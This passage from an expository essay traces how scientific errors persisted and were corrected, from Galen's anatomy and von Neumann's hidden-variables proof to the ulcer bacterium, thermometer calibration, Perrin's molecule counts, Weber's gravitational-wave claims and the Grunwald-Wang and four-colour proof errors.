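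Greenberg then simulated a literature in which everyone who cited the supporting data had also cited the critical data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became authorities. This shows that the field's confidence in the claim depended on who cited what, but it doesn't prove the claim false, since the critical papers might be mistaken too. Greenberg chose the claim for its importance to patients, so it tells us little about how common the pattern is, but others have found it elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes it in 51 studies of an operation to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, but cited an article questioning the operation only twice. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* applies the method to figures for irrigation's share of the world's food and water,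 across networks of 764 and 2,926 documents, and concludes that the figures lack empirical support.

### Galen and the jawbone

Galen, a Greek physician born in 129 AD, wrote the anatomy that doctors in Europe and the Islamic world studied for well over a thousand years. He learned most of it by dissecting apes, pigs and other animals. He taught that the human lower jaw consists of two bones joined at the chin, which is true of dogs and newborn babies, but in humans the two halves fuse in the first year or so. He also taught that blood seeps from the right side of the heart to the left through tiny pores in the wall between them, but the wall has no such pores.

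Around 1200, Abd al-Latif al-Baghdadi, a physician from Baghdad teaching in Cairo, examined human skeletons outside the city. He reported that in more than two thousand skulls the lower jaw was always a single bone, not two as Galen had taught. He admired Galen but concluded that the senses were more trustworthy. In 1242 another physician in Cairo, Ibn al-Nafis, rejected Galen's claim that blood passes through pores in the wall between the two sides of the heart. He wrote that the wall is solid, so the blood must go from the right side to the lungs, mix with air there and return to the left side. By his own account he did not practise dissection, and he seems to have reached this conclusion largely by reasoning about what others had described.

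Neither correction became standard teaching. Andreas Vesalius, who taught anatomy at Padua, described the jaw as one bone in his illustrated anatomy of 1543, nearly fourteen centuries after Galen and more than three after Abd al-Latif. Vesalius realized that Galen had been describing animals. He was more cautious about the heart. In 1543 he found no pores in the wall between the ventricles but still wrote that blood passed through it, and marvelled at the Creator's work. He expressed open doubt only in the 1555 edition. European anatomists described the blood's passage through the lungs in print in the 1550s, and historians still disagree about whether any of them had heard of Ibn al-Nafis. Modern scholars learned of his account only in 1924, when an Egyptian doctor found the manuscript in Berlin.

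The earlier corrections came to nothing because doctors seldom had a body to check them against. *Post-Mortem Pedagogy* puts the period without human dissection at about 1,500 years from the third century BC, and points to religious beliefs about keeping the body whole and to physicians who thought anatomy had little practical use. The lack of bodies is a good explanation for the heart but a poor one for the jaw, which anyone with access to an old graveyard could have inspected.

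The corrections were also in places where few anatomists would look. Abd al-Latif reported the jaw in a description of Egypt that also covered its plants, its monuments and a famine. The nineteenth-century *Biographical Dictionary of the Society for the Diffusion of Useful Knowledge* credits him with 166 works, nearly a quarter of them medical, but only the book on Egypt had been printed or translated by then. Ibn al-Nafis wrote about the heart in a commentary on the anatomy of Avicenna, whose *Canon* was the standard medical textbook. Scribes had to copy these books by hand, and European doctors would also have needed translations.

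Medieval Europe had only part of Galen's anatomy in Latin. According to *The Epic of the Thalamus in Anatomical Language*, an abridged version of his book on the uses of the parts of the body was the only treatise on human anatomy that surgeons and physicians could read in Latin until the fourteenth century. Nobody in the Middle Ages translated his dissection manual into Latin. Readers therefore had Galen's conclusions without the instructions that might have led some of them to find his mistakes.

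Even after Europeans began dissecting again, around 1300, they did not find the errors at once. A professor commonly read from the text while an assistant cut the body to illustrate it. When Vesalius published his corrections, his former teacher Jacobus Sylvius defended Galen and suggested that the human body had changed since antiquity. Unlike the two physicians in Cairo, Vesalius had a printing press, detailed woodcuts, and many readers who had begun to dissect and could compare the pictures with a body. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed, but better observation did not make the difference, since the two thousand jaws examined earlier were already ample evidence.

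### A proof and an objection nobody read

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of a measurement's result. Some physicists hoped that particles have further properties, called hidden variables, that fix each result in advance, so that the probabilities reflect only our ignorance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what most physicists took to be a proof that hidden variables are impossible. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) locates the flaw in one of the proof's four assumptions, that the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even for quantities that nobody can measure together.

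The spin of an electron shows what is wrong with it. A physicist can measure spin along any direction, and in suitable units the result is always +1 or −1. Call the vertical spin V, the horizontal spin H, and the spin along the diagonal between them D. No experiment can measure V and H together, but the mathematics of quantum mechanics still assigns a meaning to their sum. V + H is √2 × D, which takes a third experiment with the apparatus at 45 degrees. For 1,000 electrons prepared so that V is always +1, the theory predicts roughly this:

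- V is +1 for all 1,000, so its average is 1.
- H is +1 for 500 and −1 for 500, so its average is 0.
- D is +1 for 854 and −1 for 146, so its average is about 0.707.

The rule holds for the averages, because √2 × 0.707 = 1 and 1 + 0 = 1. Hidden variables would give every electron definite values of V, H and D. The average for one such electron is its value, so if the rule also held for single electrons, V + H would have to equal √2 × D each time. It can't, because V + H is either 2 or 0, and √2 × D is either 1.41 or −1.41. Hidden variables are therefore impossible if the rule must hold for each electron.

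However, the rule doesn't have to hold for each electron. Hidden variables only have to reproduce the averages that physicists observe over many electrons, and the values in the list do that. Von Neumann applied a rule that is true of quantum averages to hypothetical states for which there was no reason to expect it to hold.

Grete Hermann, a German mathematician and philosopher, pointed this out in 1935, writing that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption". She explained that the rule holds for ordinary quantum states because of how the theory calculates averages, but that one cannot infer that it holds for smaller groups picked out by some new feature. Assuming that it does means assuming that no such feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann was supposed to prove. The physicist John Bell made the same objection in 1966 without knowing of hers.

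According to *Grete Hermann* (2008), physicists almost completely ignored Hermann's refutation of von Neumann's proof against hidden variables for nearly thirty years and kept citing the proof. She had published the refutation in the journal of a philosophical school, in three pages of small print. In 1952 David Bohm produced a working theory with hidden variables, which gave physicists a good reason to reread the proof, but the objection did not become widely known until 1966.

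The philosopher Jeffrey Bub and, in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (2018), Dennis Dieks defend von Neumann, arguing that Hermann and Bell misread him. As Mermin and Schack report the defence, von Neumann used the rule to define the sum of quantities that cannot be measured together, and a definition cannot be a false assumption. On this reading, he claimed less than his readers thought. He claimed only that hidden variables cannot fit into the mathematical framework quantum mechanics uses to represent physical quantities, which does not exclude a theory that gives up that framework, as Bohm's does.

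Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann had already defined the sum another way, the one used above for V + H, so the rule about averages is a further claim that could be false. They also quote his conclusion that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for a non-statistical description to be possible, which is hard to reconcile with the modest reading. But even if Bub and Dieks are right, the physicists of the next three decades still inherited an error, because they accepted a theorem that von Neumann never proved. Reading his book closely would have corrected it.

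### The search that found no bacteria

The usual history of stomach ulcers centers on one influential mistake. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, reported finding no bacteria in the stomach linings of 1,180 people. According to this account, doctors concluded that bacteria could not live in the stomach and treated ulcers by reducing acid for the next three decades. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, in Perth, discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that is the main cause of ulcers, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

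Palmer's result was badly wrong. He found no bacteria in 1,180 people, but *Managing dangerous liaisons* estimates that roughly half the world's population carries the bacterium. He used a common stain that is unsuitable for these bacteria, although two researchers whose paper he cited had stressed in 1940 that a silver stain was needed. With a reliable method, his result would have been strong evidence that infection was rare. If a quarter of one per cent of people were infected, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%. His large sample reduced the risk of an unlucky choice of patients, but it could not correct for a stain that failed in the same way on every patient.

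Palmer may not have closed the question, because most researchers had already given up on bacteria when he began looking for them. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) examined 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those only included them in a list, while 145 used the word "acid" or a related word. The search covered only one database, and about twenty of the papers in it could not be obtained, but the gap between 4 and 145 is too large for these limits to matter much.

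Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons why the error lasted. Early in the century, bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not repeat their results. One of these bacteriologists, Edward Rosenow, believed the infection started in the teeth and tonsils and recommended cutting out the infected parts. When that theory collapsed, researchers lost much of their interest in bacteria. Treatments aimed at acid worked reasonably well, especially an operation to cut the nerve that controls it. Ulcers became far more common among soldiers during the Second World War, which made stress look like a cause. People kept finding bacteria in stomachs, but explained them as contamination or a consequence of the ulcer.

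Doctors also had few chances to find out otherwise. They did not routinely take samples from living stomachs before 1970, according to *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism*. Warren saw the bacteria in such samples from 1979, and he and Marshall proposed them as a cause of disease within five years. *Helicobacter pylori-Induced Chronic Gastritis and Assessing Risks for Gastric Cancer* reports that the idea met great scepticism at first but was accepted within a few years.

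The error lasted for around four decades, and Palmer was responsible for very little of that. A treatment that partly works may protect a false theory more than a bad experiment does, because it gives doctors something useful to do and a reason to think they understand the disease. The story about Palmer has itself become a small inherited error. Radomski and colleagues trace it mainly to Warren and Marshall's account, and philosophers of science built arguments on it without checking what the field believed before 1954. A 2023 review, *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, still says that Palmer's study of 1,180 samples reduced enthusiasm for research on these bacteria.

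### The case for believing the textbook

Thomas Kuhn and Michael Polanyi, who both trained as scientists, thought it would be a mistake for scientists to trust their teachers less, despite the many cases in which that trust was misplaced.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn described scientific education as unusually narrow and rigid. Students learn from textbooks rather than original papers, and they solve standard problems until they see new problems in the same way. They hear little about the theories their field discarded. Kuhn thought this left scientists poorly prepared to invent a new theory but very well prepared to develop an existing one in enough detail to expose its failures. A researcher who expects an exact result will notice when it doesn't come. Kuhn also thought resistance to change could be useful because it stops a field from abandoning a good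 theory over the first measurement that doesn't fit.

As a young chemist, around 1914 to 1916, Michael Polanyi proposed a theory of adsorption, the way gases collect on the surface of solids. In his theory, the surface attracts gas molecules over some distance, so they pile up in thick layers. Most chemists came to prefer Irving Langmuir's theory, in which the gas forms a layer one molecule deep. They also thought they knew what forces act between molecules, and those forces could not reach far enough to form Polanyi's thick layers. Albert Einstein and Fritz Haber both objected to his theory. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain a kind of attraction that could reach as far as Polanyi's theory required, but the theory was not generally accepted until decades later.

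Looking back in the journal *Science* in 1963, Polanyi thought his critics had been wrong about adsorption but right to behave as they did. He argued that scientists need a shared view of how the world works and must presume that evidence against it is mistaken, even when they can't say where the mistake lies. Otherwise they would spend their lives chasing errors and cranks.

A hypothetical example illustrates why this is reasonable. Suppose a field receives 1,000 challenges to its accepted teaching, and ten of them are right. Suppose also that a careful check gives the correct verdict 90% of the time, whether the challenge is right or wrong, and that errors in repeated checks are independent.

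| Checks a challenge must pass | Right challenges accepted | Wrong challenges accepted | Share of accepted challenges that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Two | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

If a field changed its textbooks after a single favourable check, eleven out of twelve changes would replace a truth with an error. Requiring three checks prevents nearly all of these mistakes, but it also means rejecting about a quarter of the challenges that are right. Polanyi's theory was one of the correct challenges rejected, and he accepted that such caution would sometimes have this result.

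Nobody knows how low the share of correct challenges is. Historians write about Hermann and Warren because they were right, and few people record the objections that deserved to fail. Polanyi may also have found it easier to be generous because he had been proved right and had meanwhile built a successful career in other parts of chemistry. Still, the share is unlikely to be high, given the letters physics departments receive about perpetual motion.

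The argument supports a high standard of proof only for challenges that somebody examines, so it does not cover most of the errors above. Einstein and Haber heard Polanyi out and gave reasons for disagreeing, whereas most of the physicists who cited von Neumann had never read Hermann. The neuroscientists who repeated the ten-to-one ratio had not weighed the counts that contradicted it. They could have looked for its source with almost no risk to established knowledge, and they would have found that there wasn't one.

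## How can a measuring standard be corrected when nothing better exists?

A neuroscientist who doubted the ten-to-one ratio could check it by counting cells, but a physicist who doubted a thermometer in 1750 could only compare it with other thermometers, and nobody had shown that any of those were accurate.

A liquid thermometer works because the liquid expands as it warms. The maker marks its level in freezing water as 0 and in boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into equal degrees. This assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, which can't be true of every liquid. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, wrote about the problem in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book reproduce readings from three thermometers made this way. When the mercury thermometer read 50, the alcohol thermometer read 44 and the water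 thermometer read 26.

At most one of the liquids gave the right temperature. To find out which, physicists would have to plot each liquid's volume against the true temperature and look for a straight line, but measuring the true temperature requires a thermometer they already trust. A good theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but they would need a thermometer to test the theory. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang recalls being "completely stuck" on this circular problem before he wrote his book.

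In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, tried to test thermometers without a better thermometer by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating how warm the mixture should be. On his scale, where water boils at 80, a mixture that should have been at 40 gave 38.6 on a mercury thermometer, 33.7 on an alcohol one and 19.2 on a water one. De Luc concluded that mercury was the best liquid for thermometers. But his calculation assumed that it takes the same heat to warm water by one degree whether the water is cold or hot. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were really warmer than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's assumption was nearly right, but he could not have shown this without a thermometer he could already trust.

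### From skin to thermoscope

Before people had instruments, their standard for temperature was how hot or cold things felt. The first instruments were thermoscopes, glass tubes without numbers in which a liquid rose as it got warmer. People trusted thermoscopes because they mostly agreed with the sense of touch.

They then found cases where the thermoscope and sensation disagreed. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into the same bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope in that bucket shows only one level. Chang points out that people trusted the thermoscope over sensation in such cases, although they had first accepted it because it agreed with sensation. They could do this without knowing how warm the water really was, because the two hands gave conflicting sensations of the same water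 and could not both be right.

### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault applied the same idea to thermometers. He required thermometers of the same type to agree with each other even when they were built differently, and he called this comparability. If they gave different temperatures for the same bath, the type could not be reliable, whatever the true temperature was. He used this test without trying to prove that any fluid expands evenly.

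Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test. He built them from several kinds of glass and compared them with an air thermometer, which measures the pressure of trapped air as it warms. The table gives his readings for two of the glasses, in degrees Celsius.

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal glass | Mercury in ordinary glass | Gap between the two mercury readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
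| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

In a mercury thermometer, the glass expands too, by about a seventh as much as the mercury, and each kind of glass expands differently. Air expands so much more than mercury that the glass hardly matters. Regnault filled two air thermometers to different pressures, one about a quarter lower than the other, and the largest difference he found between their readings was 0.29 degrees, at about 340 degrees.

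His apparatus even contained mercury thermometers, which he needed to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes connecting its parts. Any error in their readings had little effect on the result, because the tubes held little air and stayed fairly cool, and mercury thermometers agree well at such temperatures.

Regnault's test could show that a type of thermometer was bad, but not that it was accurate. If every air thermometer showed a true temperature of t degrees as t²/100, they would all still read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. They would also all read 25 in a bath at 50 degrees, so Regnault would have found perfect agreement. Tests of consistency can't detect an error that is the same every time, such as when a language model gives the same wrong answer however the question is phrased.

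The test also could not have chosen between two types of thermometer that both passed but disagreed with each other. This could have happened because not all gases behave alike. A thermometer that Regnault filled with an acidic sulphur gas read almost three degrees below the air thermometer at about 320 degrees. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that he could always have varied something else, such as the shape of the bulb, and had to judge when the agreement was good enough to proceed.

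### Correcting a standard with its own results

In what Chang calls epistemic iteration, researchers start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then use what they learn to correct it. His simplest example is a problem Daniel Fahrenheit had when mixing liquids. The vessel gives off or absorbs heat, which changes the mixture's final temperature. Ideally the vessel would start at that final temperature, but the experiment is meant to find it. According to NYU's notes, Chang's solution is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measure the mixture's temperature, bring the vessel to that temperature and repeat.

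Say the hot liquid is at 80 degrees and the cold one at 20. The hot one takes twice as much heat to warm by a degree as the cold one does, so on their own they would settle at 60. The vessel takes as much heat as the cold liquid:

- vessel at 50: (2 × 80 + 20 + 50) / 4 = 57.5
- vessel at 57.5: (2 × 80 + 20 + 57.5) / 4 = 59.4
- vessel at 59.4: (2 × 80 + 20 + 59.4) / 4 = 59.8

Each round removes three-quarters of the remaining error, even though the experimenter never knows that the answer is 60. But if the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the readings will settle just as consistently at 62. Repetition removes the vessel's error because each result depends less on the starting guess than the one before, but it can't remove the thermometer's error, which is the same in every round.

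Physicists later corrected the air thermometer in a similar way. Lord Kelvin had defined a temperature scale by the work that an ideal heat engine could do, which does not depend on how any particular substance expands. Nobody could build such an engine, but an ideal gas would follow Kelvin's scale exactly, and air follows it closely. Hugh Callendar and Henry Le Chatelier used ordinary thermometer readings to work out how far a real gas departs from the ideal, and then corrected the readings. Starting from slightly wrong temperatures did little harm, because a correction of a tenth of a degree that is wrong by 1% leaves an error of only a thousandth of a degree.

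Iteration doesn't guarantee improvement. Chang compares it to Newton's method for solving equations, which repeatedly refines a guess but can move away from the solution if the first guess is bad. He calls alchemy a glorious dead end because it produced useful discoveries even though its starting point led nowhere.

The new standard also has to be calibrated independently of the old one, or comparing them can't reveal the old one's errors. If an instrument maker marks an alcohol thermometer degree by degree against a mercury one, the two will agree perfectly because the maker has copied every error in the mercury scale. If the maker marks only the freezing and boiling points and divides the rest evenly, the two can disagree, which would show that at least one scale is wrong. Similarly, X-ray measurements were useless as a check on Millikan's value for the electron's charge until physicists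 stopped using that value to calculate the X-ray wavelengths.

Even a standard that is right by definition can come into doubt. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), gives the example of the kilogram, which from 1889 to 2019 was the mass of one platinum-alloy cylinder kept in Paris. By definition the cylinder could not gain or lose mass. But metrologists compared it with other prototypes and found that the masses had drifted apart. Weighing could not show which had changed. They suspected the Paris cylinder because they knew how its mass could have changed. Metal picks up contaminants from the air and loses material when it is cleaned or scuffed.

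Boyd's other example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Its physicists use their own measurements of a heavy particle, the top quark, to calibrate the detectors for later measurements of it. The first calibration used values from a different accelerator, the Tevatron near Chicago, which provided an independent check that the alcohol thermometer copied from the mercury one lacked. Boyd doubts that physicists would have trusted the later calibrations without that check.

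Independent checks can help even when each is poor. In the eighteenth century the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much clay shrank in them. His critics relied on other effects, such as the expansion of air or the time a hot object took to cool, and thought his temperatures were much too high. According to NYU's notes, Chang found that each rival method was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

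### Counting molecules

The most famous agreement of this kind helped settle whether atoms exist, which some leading scientists still doubted in 1900. If atoms exist, a mole of a substance must contain a definite number of molecules, called Avogadro's number and now known to be 6.022 × 10²³. A mole is the amount whose weight in grams equals the substance's molecular weight, such as 18 grams of water.

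The French physicist Jean Perrin found it by counting specks of resin under a microscope. Perrin (1909), in *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire*, reasoned that if water consists of moving molecules, they will keep knocking the specks about and stop them from all sinking to the bottom. The specks should thin out with height, as air does up a mountain. If n₀ is the number at one level and n the number at a height h above it, then:

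- ln(n₀/n) = Nmgh / RT

N is Avogadro's number, m the mass of a speck less the mass of the water it displaces, g the acceleration of gravity, R the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. Everything except N can be measured. In one series the specks had a radius of 0.212 thousandths of a millimetre, which makes m about 8.26 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. For every 100 specks at the lower level, Perrin counted 12 at a level 0.09 millimetres higher:

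- N = (8.31 × 293 × 2.12) / (8.26 × 10⁻¹⁸ × 9.81 × 9 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 7.1 × 10²³

In his second method, Perrin followed single specks as they wandered. In 1905 Albert Einstein had worked out how far a speck should drift in a given time if molecules were pushing it. Einstein wrote that a failed prediction would be "a weighty argument" against the molecular theory of heat, as quoted in *Einstein, Perrin, and Avogadro's Number*. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes*, Perrin collected thirteen values of Avogadro's number, some from his own work and some from other people's. These are eight of them.

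| Method | Avogadro's number (× 10²³) |
|---|---|
| Resistance of gases to flow | 6.2 |
| Number of specks at different heights | 6.83 |
| Drift of single specks | 6.88 |
| Rotation of larger specks | 6.5 |
| Cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point | 7.5 |
| Colours of light from a hot body | 6.4 |
| Charge carried by particles from radium | 6.25 |
| Helium produced by radium | 6.4 |

It is hard to see why these methods would agree if there were no molecules to count. Suppose, as a rough model, that each method would otherwise have given an arbitrary result within a range of a factor of 100, with every power of ten equally likely. The chance that a second method lands within a factor of 1.25 of the first is then about one in ten, and the chance that five other methods all do is about one in 100,000.

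That figure assumes that the methods are independent, and some of Perrin's were not fully independent. For instance, counting the specks and following their drift both require the specks' radius. But an error in the radius would have made the two results disagree. If Perrin had measured the radius 4% too small, the result from counting would have been 13% too high and the result from drift only 4% too high.

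Eleven of the thirteen values in Perrin's table are above today's figure, and their average is 6.6, about 10% too high. Millikan's charge for the electron, which was slightly wrong, implies 6.06. Perrin's table was very good evidence that molecules exist, because no likely mistake would make such different methods agree even roughly. It was much weaker evidence for the second digit, because an upward bias could easily survive averaging.

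### When there is nothing known to test the detector on

The most serious challenge to this account is Harry Collins's experimenters' regress: physicists need a good detector to get the right result, but they need to know the right result to tell whether the detector is good. Perrin's methods agreed with one another, and Regnault could start from the freezing and boiling points of water. But in the dispute over Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, the experiments disagreed and nobody had a known wave to test a detector on.

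Weber, at the University of Maryland, hung a large aluminium bar in a vacuum and attached crystals that turned its vibrations into an electrical signal. A passing gravitational wave should have made the bar ring very faintly. Feiten recounts in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* that Weber claimed about seven signals a day in 1969. Sceptics objected that a universe giving off so much energy would soon burn itself up. Weber then compared two bars in different places, and shifted one record in time relative to the other to see how many matches arose by chance.

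Weber criticized all six experiments that found no gravitational waves, and his critics found fault with five of them. Collins contrasts this with building a laser, which everyone agrees works once it can vaporize concrete. When he asked physicists how they decided which gravitational-wave experiments to believe, they mentioned the experimenters' personalities, nationality and the prestige of their universities. Feiten points out that the physicists could also have used scientific criteria.

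In Collins's account, most of the negative results were inconclusive, because a group that found nothing might have built a poor detector. He attributes the end of the dispute, around 1975, largely to the physicist Richard Garwin, who was the first to say in print, without qualification, that Weber was wrong, after which others did the same.

Allan Franklin's reply rests largely on a test in which the critics used short pulses of known energy as a substitute for gravitational waves. Weber's method of analysis missed these pulses. Weber answered that real waves came in longer pulses, which his method was better at finding. The critics searched for long pulses too and found none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Weber once reported matching signals from two detectors whose data had been taken four hours apart.

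Weber was also suspected of adjusting his analysis until signals appeared. In a 2016 chapter, Franklin and Collins quote a physicist who said Weber tried a dozen ways of processing the data and twenty thresholds for what counted as a signal. This was hearsay, but if true, it would have made a false signal much more likely. In a single analysis, noise alone has a 0.27% chance of producing a peak three standard deviations from its expected level. Across 240 independent analyses (12 methods times 20 thresholds), the chance of at least one such peak would be 48%. Analyses of the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 0.27%.

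Collins argues that a substitute works only if it resembles the real thing. One physicist objected at the time that a pulse applied to one end of a bar differs from a wave acting on the whole bar. Collins thinks Weber could have held out longer if he had refused to accept the test. Collins says he never called the critics irrational or replication impossible. Franklin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, calls the case atypical because in most experiments nobody has reason to doubt the substitute.

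Collins is right that no test could have forced Weber to give up. But to reject each unfavorable result, Weber would have had to make a new claim about gravitational waves, and other people could check some of those claims, as they did with the long pulses. Collins and Franklin have since come closer to agreement. Boyd quotes their joint chapter, in which Collins concedes that criteria like Franklin's are necessary but still considers them insufficient "where dispute runs deep".

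Boyd also separates the regress from a second problem. Pulses of known energy break Collins's circle, but someone had to measure that energy with another instrument, which someone had calibrated against a third. This chain goes back to instruments like Regnault's air thermometer, which physicists accepted provisionally and later corrected, and it has no first instrument that was certainly right.

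The physicists who announced the first detection of gravitational waves in 2016 also had no known wave to test their instruments on. They calibrated the detectors by pushing their mirrors with laser light of known power. Two detectors 3,000 kilometres apart then recorded the same pattern within a hundredth of a second of each other. The waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

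## How are errors found in proofs that experts accepted?

For fifteen years, nobody seems to have noticed that Wilhelm Grunwald's theorem in number theory was false. Physicists could compare a doubtful thermometer with other thermometers, but number theorists who wanted to check the theorem had only his proof and the rest of mathematics.

In 1931 Helmut Hasse, Richard Brauer and Emmy Noether proved all but one step of an important theorem in algebra. The missing step required number systems that behave in a chosen way at a few chosen primes. Roquette (2004) recounts in *The Brauer-Hasse-Noether theorem in historical perspective* that they were rushing to get the paper into a birthday volume. For the missing step, they cited a footnote in another of Hasse's papers, which only promised a proof elsewhere. Hasse later saw that the methods in the thesis of Grunwald, his doctoral student, could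 supply the proof, and in 1933 Grunwald published a proof of a much stronger theorem than Hasse needed.

George Whaples published a simpler proof in 1942. In 1948 a student presented it in Emil Artin's seminar at Princeton. John Tate, who attended, told Roquette that he was in Artin's office some days later when another participant, Shianghao Wang, brought in a counterexample to one of the proof's lemmas. Within an hour or two Wang had found a counterexample to the theorem itself. Tate remembered everyone's astonishment that "a famous theorem with two published proofs" could be wrong, when the whole seminar had just heard one of them.

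Grunwald's mistake was in a lemma from his own thesis. The lemma concerned any prime number p, and he had not seen that p = 2 needed special care.

### Sixteen is almost an eighth power

*The Grunwald–Wang Theorem and Isomorphic Radical Extensions* (Zhang, 2017) describes a consequence of Grunwald's theorem, a result in advanced algebra, for ordinary numbers. Say that a whole number a passes the test for a prime p if some whole number x makes x⁸ − a divisible by p. Any eighth power of a whole number, such as 256 = 2⁸, passes for every prime. Grunwald's theorem implies the converse, that any number which passes for all but finitely many primes is the eighth power of a whole number. Wang's counterexample was 16, which passes for every prime but is not the eighth power of a whole number.

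To see why 16 passes, factorize:

- x⁸ − 16 = (x⁴ − 4)(x⁴ + 4) = (x² − 2)(x² + 2)(x² − 2x + 2)(x² + 2x + 2)

A prime p divides the product if it divides any of the four factors. The last two are (x − 1)² + 1 and (x + 1)² + 1. So 16 passes the test for p if 2, −2 or −1 is a square modulo p, meaning that number differs from some square number by a multiple of p.

For any odd prime p, at least one of −1, 2 and −2 is a square modulo p. Half of the nonzero remainders on division by p are squares and half are not. Multiplying them all by a fixed non-square turns the squares into non-squares. This accounts for all the non-squares, so the non-squares must turn into squares. The product of two non-squares is therefore a square, so if neither −1 nor 2 is a square modulo p, their product, −2, is.

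With x = 3, for example, the four factors of x⁸ − 16 are 7, 11, 5 and 17, so 3⁸ − 16 is divisible by all four primes. Setting x = 1 gives a multiple of 3, and x = 6 gives a multiple of 13. Yet the only real numbers whose eighth power is 16 are √2 and −√2, and both are irrational.

Such exceptions are rare. Zhang's corrected version of the theorem implies that, for eighth powers, the only exceptions are 16 times an eighth power. Only three of these are below a million: 16, 4,096 and 104,976. For squares, cubes and every other power not divisible by 8, the theorem has no exceptions among the rational numbers. Somebody who tested it on a few hundred random numbers would almost certainly have found that it held.

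### Why the second proof did not help

Whaples's proof was a poor independent check on Grunwald's. According to Lorenz and Roquette, in *The theorem of Grunwald-Wang in the setting of valuation theory*, both proofs relied on the same branch of number theory, and Whaples's improvement was to avoid some analytic methods that Grunwald had needed. Whaples also knew what he was supposed to prove. The theorem fails only when the power is divisible by 8, so a proof could be sound for every odd prime and go wrong only at 2, and someone who already believed the theorem would have little reason to examine that case closely.

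A failed attempt to find another proof would probably not have alerted others to the error either. The mathematician would have blamed their own lack of skill and published nothing, much as the three researchers stopped their study when they could not find 48 chromosomes in liver cells.

Readers also check proofs less closely than one might expect. Five months after her paper with Hasse and Brauer was finished, Noether did not know that it contained the proof of one of its main steps. She explained to Hasse that she "had only skimmed through" his version. Referees may not check much more closely. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard's description of them as "convincing themselves that the methods used in the paper are strong enough". Grunwald's methods would have passed that test, since they were strong enough to prove nearly all of his theorem.

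In 1950 Hasse and Wang independently published correct versions. Hasse also showed that the weaker statement he had needed in 1931 was true in every case. The theorem of Brauer, Hasse and Noether therefore still held, although its published proof had relied on a false statement.

### Four colours

Wang disproved Grunwald's theorem with a single number as a counterexample. When a theorem is true but its proof is wrong, there is no counterexample, so somebody has to find the faulty step, as Hermann did with von Neumann's argument against hidden variables.

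In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a London barrister and mathematician, published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Kempe showed that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put the country back. If its neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free. In another case, the country has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in that order around it.

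1. Start from the red neighbour and mark every country that can be reached from it by crossing only red and blue countries. Mathematicians now call this a Kempe chain.
2. If the blue neighbour is not in the chain, swap red and blue throughout the chain. The red neighbour turns blue, and red becomes free for the missing country.
3. If the blue neighbour is in the chain, the chain and the missing country form a ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. A chain of green and yellow countries starting from the green neighbour can't cross this ring, so swapping those two colours frees green.

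This argument is correct, but when a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two colour swaps. Each swap is allowed on its own, but the first can change the colour of countries that the second relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer in Durham, drew a map of 25 countries on which Kempe's two swaps give the same colour to two countries that share a border. The map can easily be coloured with four colours by other means, so it refuted Kempe's proof but left the theorem open.

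Much of Kempe's work survived. Heawood used Kempe's chains to prove that five colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, kept Kempe's plan but replaced his short list of cases with well over a thousand, which they checked by computer.

The four-colour theorem also had a second proof, by the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait in 1880. That was wrong too.

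### A style that hid its errors

Kempe and Grunwald each relied on a step precise enough to be proved false. A group of Italian geometers made errors that were harder to find because many of their steps were too vague to refute.

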